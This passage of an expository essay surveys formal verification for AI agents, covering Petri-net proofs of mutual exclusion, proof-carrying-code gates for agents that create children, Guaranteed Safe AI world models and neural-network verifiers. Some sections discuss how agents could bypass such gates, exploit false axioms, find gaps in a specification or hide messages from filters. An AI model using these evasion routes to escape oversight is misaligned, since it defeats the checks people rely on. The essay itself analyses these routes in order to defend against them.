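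The system starts at (1, 1, 0). It can take three kinds of step:

start a helper: needs one idle helper, and adds (1, 0, 0)

take the token: needs one idle helper and one free token, and adds (−1, −1, 1)

return the token: needs one writing helper, and adds (1, 1, −1)

Let f be the number of free tokens and w the number of writing helpers. At the start, f = 1 and w = 0, so f + w = 1. Starting a helper changes neither number. Taking the token lowers f by one and raises w by one, and returning it does the reverse. No step changes f + w, so it is always 1. Since f can't be negative, w is at most 1, so two helpers never edit the lease at the same time.

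The number of idle helpers doesn't appear in the invariant, so the proof holds for any number of them. Like the induction over descendants, the proof covers agents that don't exist yet. It also doesn't require helpers to return the token. A helper that keeps the token forever stops everyone else from editing, which violates a liveness property but not this safety property.

The proof depends on each new helper starting idle. If a writing helper could start an exact copy of itself, including its memory, the copy would start out writing too. That step adds (0, 0, 1), so f + w becomes 2. Real systems also often take the token back from a helper that stops responding, so that one crashed helper doesn't block the rest. If that helper was only slow, it may resume writing after another helper has the token. The model has no step for taking the token back, so an engineer who adds one needs a new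 proof.

### Finding the answer automatically

The lease system is an example of a Petri net, a model that counts the things of each kind and whose steps add or remove fixed numbers of them. (Some of the literature uses an equivalent model called a vector addition system.) Bloem and colleagues explain that any system of identical finite-state agents that interact in pairs, where any agent can meet any other, can be turned into a Petri net by counting the agents in each state. Creating an agent then increases one of these counts.

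In the lease example, the invariant was easy to guess. An algorithm can settle the question without guessing, because extra agents never prevent a step in a Petri net. If two writing helpers can arise from some configuration, they can also arise from any configuration with at least as many of each kind. The coverability problem is whether the system can reach a configuration with at least certain numbers of each kind, such as at least two writing helpers.

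One method works backwards from the danger. The smallest bad configuration is (0, 0, 2). The algorithm looks for the smallest configurations from which one step leads to it or to something larger, and then repeats this for each new configuration found, discarding any that is at least as large as another on the list. Going back through "take the token" gives (1, 1, 1), and going back through it again gives (2, 2, 0). One idle helper is enough there, because it can start the other, so (1, 2, 0) replaces (2, 2, 0). The configuration (0, 1, 1) also leads to (1, 2, 0), when the writing helper returns its token, so it replaces (1, 1, 1). Nothing new appears after that, and the final list is

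(0, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1), (1, 2, 0)

The starting configuration (1, 1, 0) isn't at least as large as any of these, so the system is safe. In all three, the free tokens and writing helpers add up to 2, so the search has in effect recovered the invariant. The search also always ends. By Dickson's lemma, any endless sequence of equal-length lists of whole numbers contains a list that is at least as large as an earlier one in every position, so the algorithm can't keep finding new configurations forever.

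This would fail if a step could require that no agent be in a particular state. An extra agent could then block a step, and the agents could again simulate a two-counter machine.

### What the procedures cost

The cost depends on the number of counts to keep, which is the number of different states an agent can be in, plus any shared resources. The number of agents doesn't matter, since the answer covers every number. Charles Rackoff proved that if a bad configuration is coverable at all, a run of limited length covers it. *A Note on the Parameterised Complexity of Coverability in Vector Addition Systems* (2025) gives his limit, for a problem of size n with d counts, as

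n to the power 2^O(d log d)

*Coverability in VASS Revisited* (2023) improved this to the best possible bound. An algorithm can therefore decide coverability using memory exponential in the size of the problem. Richard Lipton had already shown that some instances need that much, so the problem is called EXPSPACE-complete. For a fixed number of counts, the time needed is only polynomial in the numbers involved. So a company that wants a proof has good reason to keep its agents' programs small, but much less reason to limit how many agents run.

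Checking whether the system can reach an exact state, such as two writing helpers and no idle ones, is harder than checking whether it can have too many of something. The exact problem is also decidable, but *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026) cites a proof that it isn't primitive recursive, so no fixed tower of exponentials bounds its worst-case running time. Most safety properties limit how many of something there can be, so they need only the easier check.

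Decidability also depends on how agents communicate. If one agent can signal to all the others at once, as with a stop command, safety properties remain decidable, but liveness properties don't. In a tree of agents, messages may pass only between a creator and its children. Bloem and colleagues report that if messages reach only an agent's neighbours and never get lost, and the network may contain arbitrarily long paths, no algorithm can decide in general whether some agent can reach a given state. This is because a long chain of agents can serve as a computer's memory. The problem becomes decidable if there is a fixed limit on path length, and in a tree, limiting the number of generations limits path length.

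Safety can still be checked over unlimited generations if creators and children communicate less. In a recursive Petri net, each agent has its own counts, can start a child with a new set of counts, and receives a result only when the child finishes. *Coverability, Termination, and Finiteness in Recursive Petri Nets* (2021) proves that coverability is EXPSPACE-complete for these nets, as it is for ordinary Petri nets, so tracking which agent created which doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class.

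### What the agents know

Researchers who study multi-agent systems often want to prove what agents know as well as what they do. In the logics they use, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible state of the system that looks the same to that agent as the current one. In the lease example, a helper that is writing knows that nobody else is, because nobody else is writing in any reachable configuration where it is writing. An idle helper that can't see the token doesn't know whether anyone is writing.

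Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, found cutoffs for properties of this kind, and they developed the approach further in a 2016 journal article. The general problem is undecidable, so they defined a class of systems for which checking one system of the cutoff size shows whether a property holds at every size. They tried the method on a robot example and built it into MCMAS, an open-source model checker for multi-agent systems.

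Each class of systems needs its own proof of a cutoff, as *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems* (2021) points out. It instead represents the states of systems of every size as strings of symbols, and sets of states as finite automata that recognise those strings. This method automatically solves the muddy children puzzle for any number of children. In the puzzle, children work out from each other's answers whether their own foreheads are dirty. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) also avoids cutoffs, by describing the systems in logical formulas that an automatic solver can handle.

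### Two attempts for language-model agents

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) applies temporal logic to agents built on language models. In its model, a host agent receives the user's request, divides it into sub-tasks, and gives these to other agents and tools. The paper lists 16 properties that the host should have and 14 for the life of a sub-task, from creation to completion or failure. One safety property is that the host never calls an outside agent that hasn't passed validation. One liveness property is that every request eventually gets a response.

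Nobody has yet proved that a system meets these requirements. The paper reports no run of a model checker, and it leaves automatically deriving models from real code to future work. It also assumes that the module that validates outside agents works correctly. Validation includes assessing an agent's behaviour, so the paper is assuming much of what one would like to prove, and by Rice's theorem no such module could be right about every program.

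A model checker would probably have been useful even for checking the list of properties, because some of them conflict. Suppose the rent estimate depends on the rent collector's figures, and the collector fails permanently. The host must not start the estimate until the collector's sub-task is complete, and must not respond to the user until it has started every sub-task, but it must eventually respond. It can't meet all three requirements unless it drops the estimate from its plan, and the properties don't require it to do that.

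*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) fixes in advance which types of agent can exist. A human expert describes the field of work, such as medical billing, and a language model derives a finite set of roles from the description. Each agent sees only the data its role needs and can't change anything itself. It sends proposed changes to a central "meta-agent", which works out what the new state would be, checks it against a list of invariants, and then makes or refuses the change.

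In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase is fine alone, but if each agent looks only at its own accounts, both may go ahead and overspend. The meta-agent approves whichever proposal arrives first and refuses the other. Sterling's main theorem is that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach, even if the agents hallucinate or deliberately make bad proposals. A human supervisor can overrule the meta-agent, but the guarantee then depends on the supervisor's changes also respecting the invariants.

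The theorem is believable because a system that checks every change before making it will never make one that fails the check. The evidence for the details is weaker than a machine-checked proof. Sterling writes that a language model generated about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, and that he caught errors in earlier versions but the current ones look good to him. Working code exists for two fields, but the theorem is about a mathematical description of the architecture. Sterling advises builders to add a separate layer of monitoring because real software has bugs.

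His design also has exactly one agent for each role, and the set of agents doesn't change during a run, so no agent creates another. This seems to be a limit of the presentation more than of the idea. The argument needs every change to pass through the meta-agent, however many agents send proposals. The state the meta-agent controls must also include everything important. Otherwise, an agent with its own email account, for example, could write to the landlord without proposing anything.

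*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal verification for LLM agents, lists the "translation bottleneck" and the "scalability gap" among the open problems. Parameterised verification helps with scale when there are many agents of a few types, but it doesn't help translate a request in ordinary English into a formula.

### A child of no known type

All these methods fix the list of agent types before the system starts, so they don't cover a creator that writes a new program for its child. In a Petri net, each new program would need new counts and new kinds of step, and if the number of counts can keep growing, Dickson's lemma no longer guarantees that the search ends. If the creator can write any program, one possible child is the helper that runs M and then emails the landlord, so the general question is undecidable again.

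Part of the proof can survive if the software treats the new agent as one that may take any permitted action, in any order. If the software itself keeps the token and refuses edits from any helper that doesn't hold it, the number of free tokens plus the number of helpers holding one still equals one, whatever code the new agent runs. But any conclusion that relied on the new agent's program is lost, including that it will eventually return the token.

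The same applies to a child with a familiar harness and newly trained weights. The existing proof still holds if it covered every choice the language model could make among the permitted actions, but it has to be redone if it relied on how the old model behaved.

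## Requiring each new program to come with a proof

When a creator writes a program of a new kind, existing proofs don't cover what that program will do. One remedy is to require the creator, which chose the design, to supply a new proof with the program.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) developed this idea for operating systems. Applications sometimes want to install code in the kernel, where it runs faster but could overwrite anything. In Necula and Lee's design, the kernel publishes a safety policy, and whoever produces the code attaches a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel runs the code only if the proof is valid. Necula and Lee called this proof-carrying code. The code can come from anyone, and the kernel doesn't have to monitor it while it runs.

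The policy has three parts: a procedure that turns any program into a logical condition for its safety, a set of axioms for proving such conditions, and a precondition that the kernel ensures is true when the program starts.

### A short program and its proof

In Necula and Lee's example, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user's process. An entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes later, a data word. A user's program may read both parts of its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero. Before starting the program, the kernel puts the address of the entry in r0, one of the processor's registers. If m(a) is the content of address a, the precondition is

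the program may read r0 and r0 + 8

if m(r0) ≠ 0, the program may write to r0 + 8

The following program copies the tag into the data word where the policy allows it:

1. read m(r0) into r1
2. if r1 = 0, go to line 4
3. write r1 to address r0 + 8
4. return

The kernel works backwards from the end. For each line, it computes what must be true for the rest of the run to be safe:

- line 4: nothing
- line 3: the program may write to r0 + 8
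- line 2: if r1 ≠ 0, the program may write to r0 + 8
- line 1: the program may read r0, and if m(r0) ≠ 0, it may write to r0 + 8

The proof has to show that the precondition implies the condition for line 1. This is easy here because the precondition contains both parts of that condition. Longer programs need longer proofs, and the producer also has to supply an invariant for a loop.

If someone deletes line 2, the program needs permission to write to r0 + 8 regardless of the tag. The precondition doesn't grant that, so the old proof fails. If someone instead changes line 3 to write r0 in place of r1, the conditions stay the same and the old proof still works. The program now does something different, but it is still safe under the policy, which restricts the addresses a program may use and not the values it writes.

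Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network packets an application receives. They wrote several by hand in assembly language, and a prototype assembler generated the proofs. Loading a filter and checking its proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, after which the filter needed no further safety checks. The filters ran faster than those produced by three existing methods, including one that inserts checks into the code.

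The filters contained no loops, which made the proofs easier to find. Necula and Lee considered generating proofs automatically one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. A producer who can't find a proof can add a check to the program, such as a test before a write, which makes the proof easier but the program slower.

### A gate that protects itself

Suppose the software that runs the lease agents has a gate, which starts a new program only after checking a proof that it obeys a policy P. P might forbid emails to the landlord. To cover all descendants, P must also require that a program

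- never alters the gate, the policy or the code of any program that has passed the gate
- never starts another program except through the gate

The invariant is then "the gate is intact and every running program obeys P". People must verify it at the start. While it holds, the running programs cannot damage or bypass the gate, because they obey P, so the next program must pass through an intact gate before it starts. If the checker is sound, that program also obeys P, and the invariant still holds.

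A child that runs on another machine may need its own copy of the gate. P must then require every child to apply the same gate, with the same policy, to its own children. This makes P refer to itself, but the child's proof only has to show that its code calls the checker before starting another program. It doesn't have to show that every program the checker accepts is safe, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. A creator could also impose a stricter policy on its child if it proves that the stricter policy implies P.

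The hardest requirement to meet is that every program must pass through the gate before it runs. An agent that writes a script and gives it to an interpreter has started a new program, even though the computer has loaded no new machine code. The gate must either check each script or rely on a proof that the interpreter satisfies P whatever script it runs. The second option works for the folder rule, but not for policies that depend on the script's purpose. The same problem arises when an agent sends instructions to a language model.

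A child could also email a program to a stranger, who runs it on a computer with no gate. P could forbid sending programs to outsiders, but it is hard to say what counts as a program, since a draft lease and a set of instructions for another company's agent are both text.

### A weak checker and a clever author

The checker can be much less capable than whatever wrote the proof, because it only has to check each line against a fixed set of axioms and rules. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that people need to understand only this checker, not the proof or the system the proof is about.

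A program's author can still exploit a bug in the checker or a false axiom. The processor that Necula and Lee used works with 64-bit numbers, so adding 8 to 2⁶⁴ − 8 gives 0. If the policy's writer had forgotten this and included the axiom "a + 8 is always greater than a", it would imply that 0 is greater than 2⁶⁴ − 8. The program's author could then use this contradiction to prove anything, including that any program is safe. Necula and Lee's rules define addition so that it wraps around correctly, but a policy for a modern agent would have many more rules to get right.

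Even a perfect checker can't establish that the policy is the right one. If P forbids only emails to the landlord, a child that publishes the company's maximum rent on a website can still have a valid proof. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm may work well in ordinary conditions but fail once an AI optimises against it. An agent that searches thousands of designs for the most effective one that satisfies P will tend to find gaps in P that help with its task. A deliberately strict policy would leave fewer gaps, but like other one-sided tests it would reject some safe programs.

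### Code written to be checked

In 2026 a group of cryptographers and security researchers tried to define the security of AI agents the way encryption's security is defined, by specifying an attacker's powers and then bounding the attacker's chance of success. They describe an AI system as an "AIOracle" with two phases. In the first, training produces a model. In the second, the model turns a prompt and context, such as retrieved documents, into a result. A condition φ is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. They don't assume that anyone can compute φ.

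They define security by a game. The attacker receives certain powers, which may include seeing the model, altering its training data or adding text to its context, and then chooses a prompt. The attacker wins if the result violates φ. Trivial wins don't count, such as training a model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. If the system satisfies φ with probability at least p when nobody attacks it, the attacker's advantage is

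Adv = Pr(attacker wins) − (1 − p)

The system is ε-secure if no efficient attacker has an advantage greater than ε. Subtracting 1 − p allows for the mistakes the system may make anyway.

For agents, the researchers propose a "creative" oracle that writes code and a "boring" oracle that accepts or rejects it. Suppose the creative oracle's code is useful with probability at least p₂, and the boring oracle judges harmlessness correctly with probability at least p₁. According to their theorem, the combined system's output is both useful and harmless with probability at least

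p₁ + p₂ − 1

With 99% for each oracle, this gives 98%.

The proof omits a case. Suppose the creative oracle always writes code that is useful but harmful, and the boring oracle always rejects it. Both do their jobs perfectly, so the formula gives 100%, yet the combined system never outputs anything useful. The theorem needs a further assumption, such as that the useful code is usually harmless. The conclusion about safety doesn't need this assumption, because harmful code can run only if the boring oracle wrongly accepts it. That happens with probability at most 1 − p₁, or 1 − p₁ + ε if the boring oracle is ε-secure and under attack.

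The researchers conclude that the creative oracle has to cooperate by writing code with enough structure and documentation for the boring oracle to verify. Necula and Lee also gave this work to the producer. Another result in cryptography suggests why the receiver can't do it instead. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, a model can hide harmful messages in its output so well that no efficient filter can distinguish the output from that of a harmless model. A gate that requires proofs doesn't need to make this distinction, because it rejects anything without a valid proof. This helps when the policy concerns what code does to files and networks, but much less with text meant for people, since nobody knows how to prove that a paragraph of English contains no hidden message.

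The same researchers show that a clearly stated policy can rule out every useful system. Suppose nobody may be able to tell whether any particular example was in a model's training data. The model learns from n labelled pictures to distinguish cats from dogs, by a method that doesn't depend on what the labels mean. If an attacker's advantage in detecting one changed example is at most ε, then swapping one label changes the probability of any given answer by at most 2ε. After all n labels have been swapped, the model must call cats dogs as reliably as it called them cats before. If it was right with probability p, the total change is 2p − 1, so

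p ≤ 1/2 + nε

Cryptographers normally want ε small enough that nε is negligible, and a model that meets this standard is hardly better than tossing a coin.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, want guarantees about what an AI does to the world outside the computer. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
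- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

Proof-carrying code fits this scheme. Its world model is a simple description of the processor, which is enough to prove which memory addresses a program writes to. Proving that an email won't cause a company to lose its lease would require a model of how the landlord would respond.

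They rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The weakest is a learned simulator that nobody can interpret. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. A specification that holds in every possible world, and so needs no model, ranks highest. The folder rule is close to this, since it doesn't depend on anything outside the computers that enforce it.

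The proof can take errors in the world model into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI is provably safe in the model for n steps, then it is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for a hundred steps but only 37% for a thousand. One remedy is to limit how long the AI runs before someone verifies it again.

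People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and interpretable, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and proving that the AI is safe whichever of them the person does. In the lease example, one might prove that the helper never reveals the company's accounts, whatever the landlord's negotiator writes. This method couldn't prove that the negotiations won't break down, because the negotiator might walk away.

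They also want software to monitor the AI while it runs and switch to a simpler backup system if the world stops matching the model. A self-driving car, for example, needs a backup that can stop it safely, since switching off its controller at speed would be dangerous.

The paper's research programme includes translating software from one programming language to another with a proof that the behaviour is unchanged, which researchers had done only in simple cases by 2024. A more distant example is a "climate agent" that designs provably safe ways to stabilise the climate. AI could do much of the proving, perhaps using a system trained only on mathematics and computer science, which would contain little information about the rest of the world. But faster proving doesn't by itself produce an accurate world model or a good specification.

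### Whether the guarantee reaches the physical world

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would work as designed. They didn't prove that the rover would land safely, and by Dickson's figures software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Proving things about biology is harder still. In 2022 a state-of-the-art simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon be able to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless.

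One defender objected that this misrepresents the proposal, which was to answer narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can produce certain known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues do propose this, and it might require little more than comparing sequences with a list. But they also propose a system that estimates whether any sequence could be harmful, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dickson's objection has considerable force against this second proposal, but little against the first.

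Omohundro replied that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday life, and that engineers have formal models grounded in them. Another participant answered that nobody could use those laws to work out in detail how water freezes under pressure without experiments. Engineers base many of their models on measurements, so the reliability of a proof about a machine depends on how accurate those measurements are.

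Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection, and argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is a good reason to use one, although an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because an AI needs to find only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's own model of the world may also be hidden in weights that nobody can interpret.

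*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* argues for formal guarantees without claiming that they solve AI safety in general. It draws on work by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who wanted minimum safety requirements for every self-driving car and a way to verify them (*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, 2017). The idea is that if a car obeys certain rules, any accident it is involved in will be somebody else's fault.

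A rule about following distance shows what such a guarantee involves. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the one in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The car behind keeps its speed for half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of

30 × 0.5 + 30²/(2 × 6) − 30²/(2 × 8) ≈ 34 metres

If worn brakes slow the car at only 5 m/s², it needs 49 metres and can hit the car in front if it keeps only a 34-metre gap. The proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions is false.

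A critic similarly argued that a car could satisfy the rules and still drive recklessly if the rules assumed the wrong things about how pedestrians behave. The essay's author replied that the guarantee was never meant to cover every accident, and adopted a suggestion to add "modulo assumptions" to the title. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likewise supports formal verification but thinks that many papers substantially overclaim.

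Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a machine is the one described in the proof. For software, the gate largely solves this problem, because it derives the safety condition from the code it is about to run, and a proof about some other program won't satisfy that condition. But if an agent runs on another company's server, its users see only its replies and can't tell which program produced them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building such systems from hardware modules that have their own safety proofs and erase their cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with them. Someone would still have to inspect the chips to confirm that the factory built what the proof describes.

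## Proving properties of a trained network

The short program in Necula and Lee's example was safe because of the test in line 2. If the child is a trained neural network, its code has no such line. The code is a loop of multiplications and additions, and it can be identical for a harmless network and a dangerous one. The two networks differ in their weights, which training adjusted to reduce an error score. The creator can print out every weight, but can't tell from any single weight what the network's goal is or why the weight has that value.

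Whether a trained network has a given input-output property is decidable, since one could in principle run the network on every input. But a network that takes just five 32-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, so a practical proof has to cover a great many of them at once.

### Bounding the output of two units

Many networks consist of layers of simple units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

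ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Suppose the helper in the lease example trains a tiny network to adjust the company's offer. The input x scores the tone of the landlord's last email from −1 to 1, and the output y is the change in the offer, in thousands of pounds. Training has produced two units:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x)

y = 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 1

The company wants a proof that y never exceeds 1. One method is to pass the whole interval of inputs through the network. If x is between −1 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 1, so y is between −1 and 3. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the property, because the calculation allows h₁ and h₂ to be 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

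Splitting the problem into cases removes the error. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y = 2h₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If x is below 0, then h₁ is 0 and the same bound follows.

The intervals get looser with depth. Suppose the output feeds into a second copy of the same two units, then a third, and so on. The true output always stays between −1 and 1. But if interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of U for one copy, it gives 2U + 1 for the next, so the bounds are 3, 7, 15 and so on, reaching 2,047 after ten copies.

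Splitting every unit into an "on" case and an "off" case would restore the exact answer, but ten copies have 20 units and so about a million combinations. Each copy turns numbers between −1 and 1 into numbers between −1 and 1, and someone who notices this invariant needs only the two cases above, for any depth. But the invariant isn't apparent from the weights, and a real trained network may not have such a simple one.

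### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Before 2017, specialised tools could verify only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a realistic case, a prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype replaced the original system's lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 networks that together took up less than three megabytes.

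Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Reluplex looks for an input that violates a given property by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It first lets the ReLUs have inconsistent inputs and outputs, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing that unit five times. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists and the property holds. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases, but the property that needed the most splitting took about 1.5 million splits across all the networks.

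Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Two require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for 42 networks, taking a total of about eight hours for one property and three and a half for the other. Another property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. Reluplex also found an input for which one network's advice disagreed with the original table, and the engineers chose to retrain that network.

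One failure was due to a fault in the specification. The property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is far away and slow. Thirty-five networks violated it because they strongly favour repeating their previous advice, which is acceptable behaviour.

These results also depend on ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but acknowledged that this didn't guarantee soundness.

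They also showed that finding a violating input is NP-complete. Anyone who has such an input can quickly check it by running the network, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true, 0 for false, and 1 − C for "not C". For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, build

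c = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

Each clause's output is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. The outputs of all n clauses can add up to n if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding violating inputs would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

The inputs must be exactly 0 or 1 for this to work, or at least close to it. The extra units that Katz and colleagues add for this purpose don't exclude values such as 1/2, but the proof is easy to repair. For each input x between 0 and 1, require that

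x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0

Only 0 and 1 satisfy this, so the theorem stands.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Researchers have compared verification tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 16 regular sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The next year's competition had 13 tools and 24 regular sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

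The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. It proved the property for 1,982 and found a counterexample for 1,182. With a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including one that Reluplex had failed to solve.

Much of the progress comes from replacing intervals with straight lines. In the rent network, for x between −1 and 1,

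h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2

h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2

When we add these bounds, x cancels out, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1. This proves the property without splitting into cases. α,β-CROWN carries bounds of this kind through all the layers and, where they are too loose, splits the problem into cases.

Its results on seven of the sets show how uneven the progress is:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
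|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

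The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the problems for the largest network let only a single pixel change. The transformers are closer to language models, which have the same basic architecture, but they have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. Even so, 77 of 200 problems remained unsettled, though each allowed every pixel value to change by at most 1/255 of its range. (The designers had removed the easiest problems beforehand.)

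Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result calls for caution because the designers had also removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly approved everything might have gone undetected.

Verifiers sometimes make mistakes. The organisers penalised the tool NeuralSAT for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One set of problems tests for such mistakes by including counterexamples that standard searches are likely to miss. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these counterexamples, while PyRAT, which came third overall, found 7. α,β-CROWN also received its only penalty on the regular problems in this set.

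The organisers eventually want every claim that a property holds to come with a proof that another program can check. Nobody would then have to trust the verifier's code, which would matter a great deal if an AI also wrote the verifier. Developers have already used Claude Code, a programming agent, to create a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second and settled 3,108 problems without a penalty.

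### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

The invariant for the ten copied layers shortened the proof because it described part of how the network worked. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Mechanistic interpretability means working out a network's algorithm from its weights. In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and the network copies the number that gets the most attention.

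Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and compared 102 ways of proving a lower bound on accuracy. Three of them show the trade between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound:

- running all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and proves the full 99.92%
- checking only sequences with at most three different numbers, and assuming the worst about the rest, takes about 2²⁵ operations and proves 95.3%
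- using more of the mechanism takes about 2²¹ operations and proves 70.2%

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and less than five percentage points weaker. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second and another 25 points weaker.

The bounds loosen because a proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose a hundred parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of up to 0.1 in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is rarely much more than 1. But unless someone can prove that the errors don't all point the same way, the proof has to allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues consider this build-up of unexplained errors a key obstacle. They found evidence that more faithful explanations of the network give tighter bounds.

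*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) applies the method in reverse, judging an explanation of a network by how short a proof it allows and how tight a bound that proof gives. It cites two other papers on compact proofs, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. This could help researchers check whether they understand a network, long before they can prove much about a large one.

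Average accuracy is the wrong thing to bound for safety, however. A proof of 95.3% accuracy still allows mistakes on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs and doesn't show which inputs they are.

### From numerical outputs to safe children

Most of the competition's problems ask whether a small change to one particular input can change the answer, so a proof for one photograph does not apply to another. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of inputs, but only one advisory at a time. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following successive advisories will avoid a collision, and left that to future work.

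The controller certificates in the table come closer to covering long runs. Each certificate is a network that marks some states of a machine as safe. The verifier must show that every marked state satisfies the safety constraints and leads to another marked state. The marked set is then an invariant, so the proof covers runs of any length. But the machines have only two to six state variables, and the proof needs a model of how they move. For the lease agents, the state would have to include anything the landlord might do.

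Text adds another difficulty. The sentence classifiers in the competition must recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate, unverified language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. The designers generate rewordings of a sentence and draw a box around their points. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, but a rewording they didn't generate may fall outside it. A counterexample may also be a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence.

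Proving that a network creates only safe agents is much further off. A language model creates an agent by writing a program one token at a time, and the proof would have to cover what that program does when it runs, including any agents it creates. There is no agreed formula for safe behavior of this kind. A verifier can't settle the question by bounding the final layer's numbers, because the same small change in those numbers might alter a comment in the code or remove a safety check. A proof about the weights would at least cover every character the model might simulate, but only if the formula described what all of them must not do.

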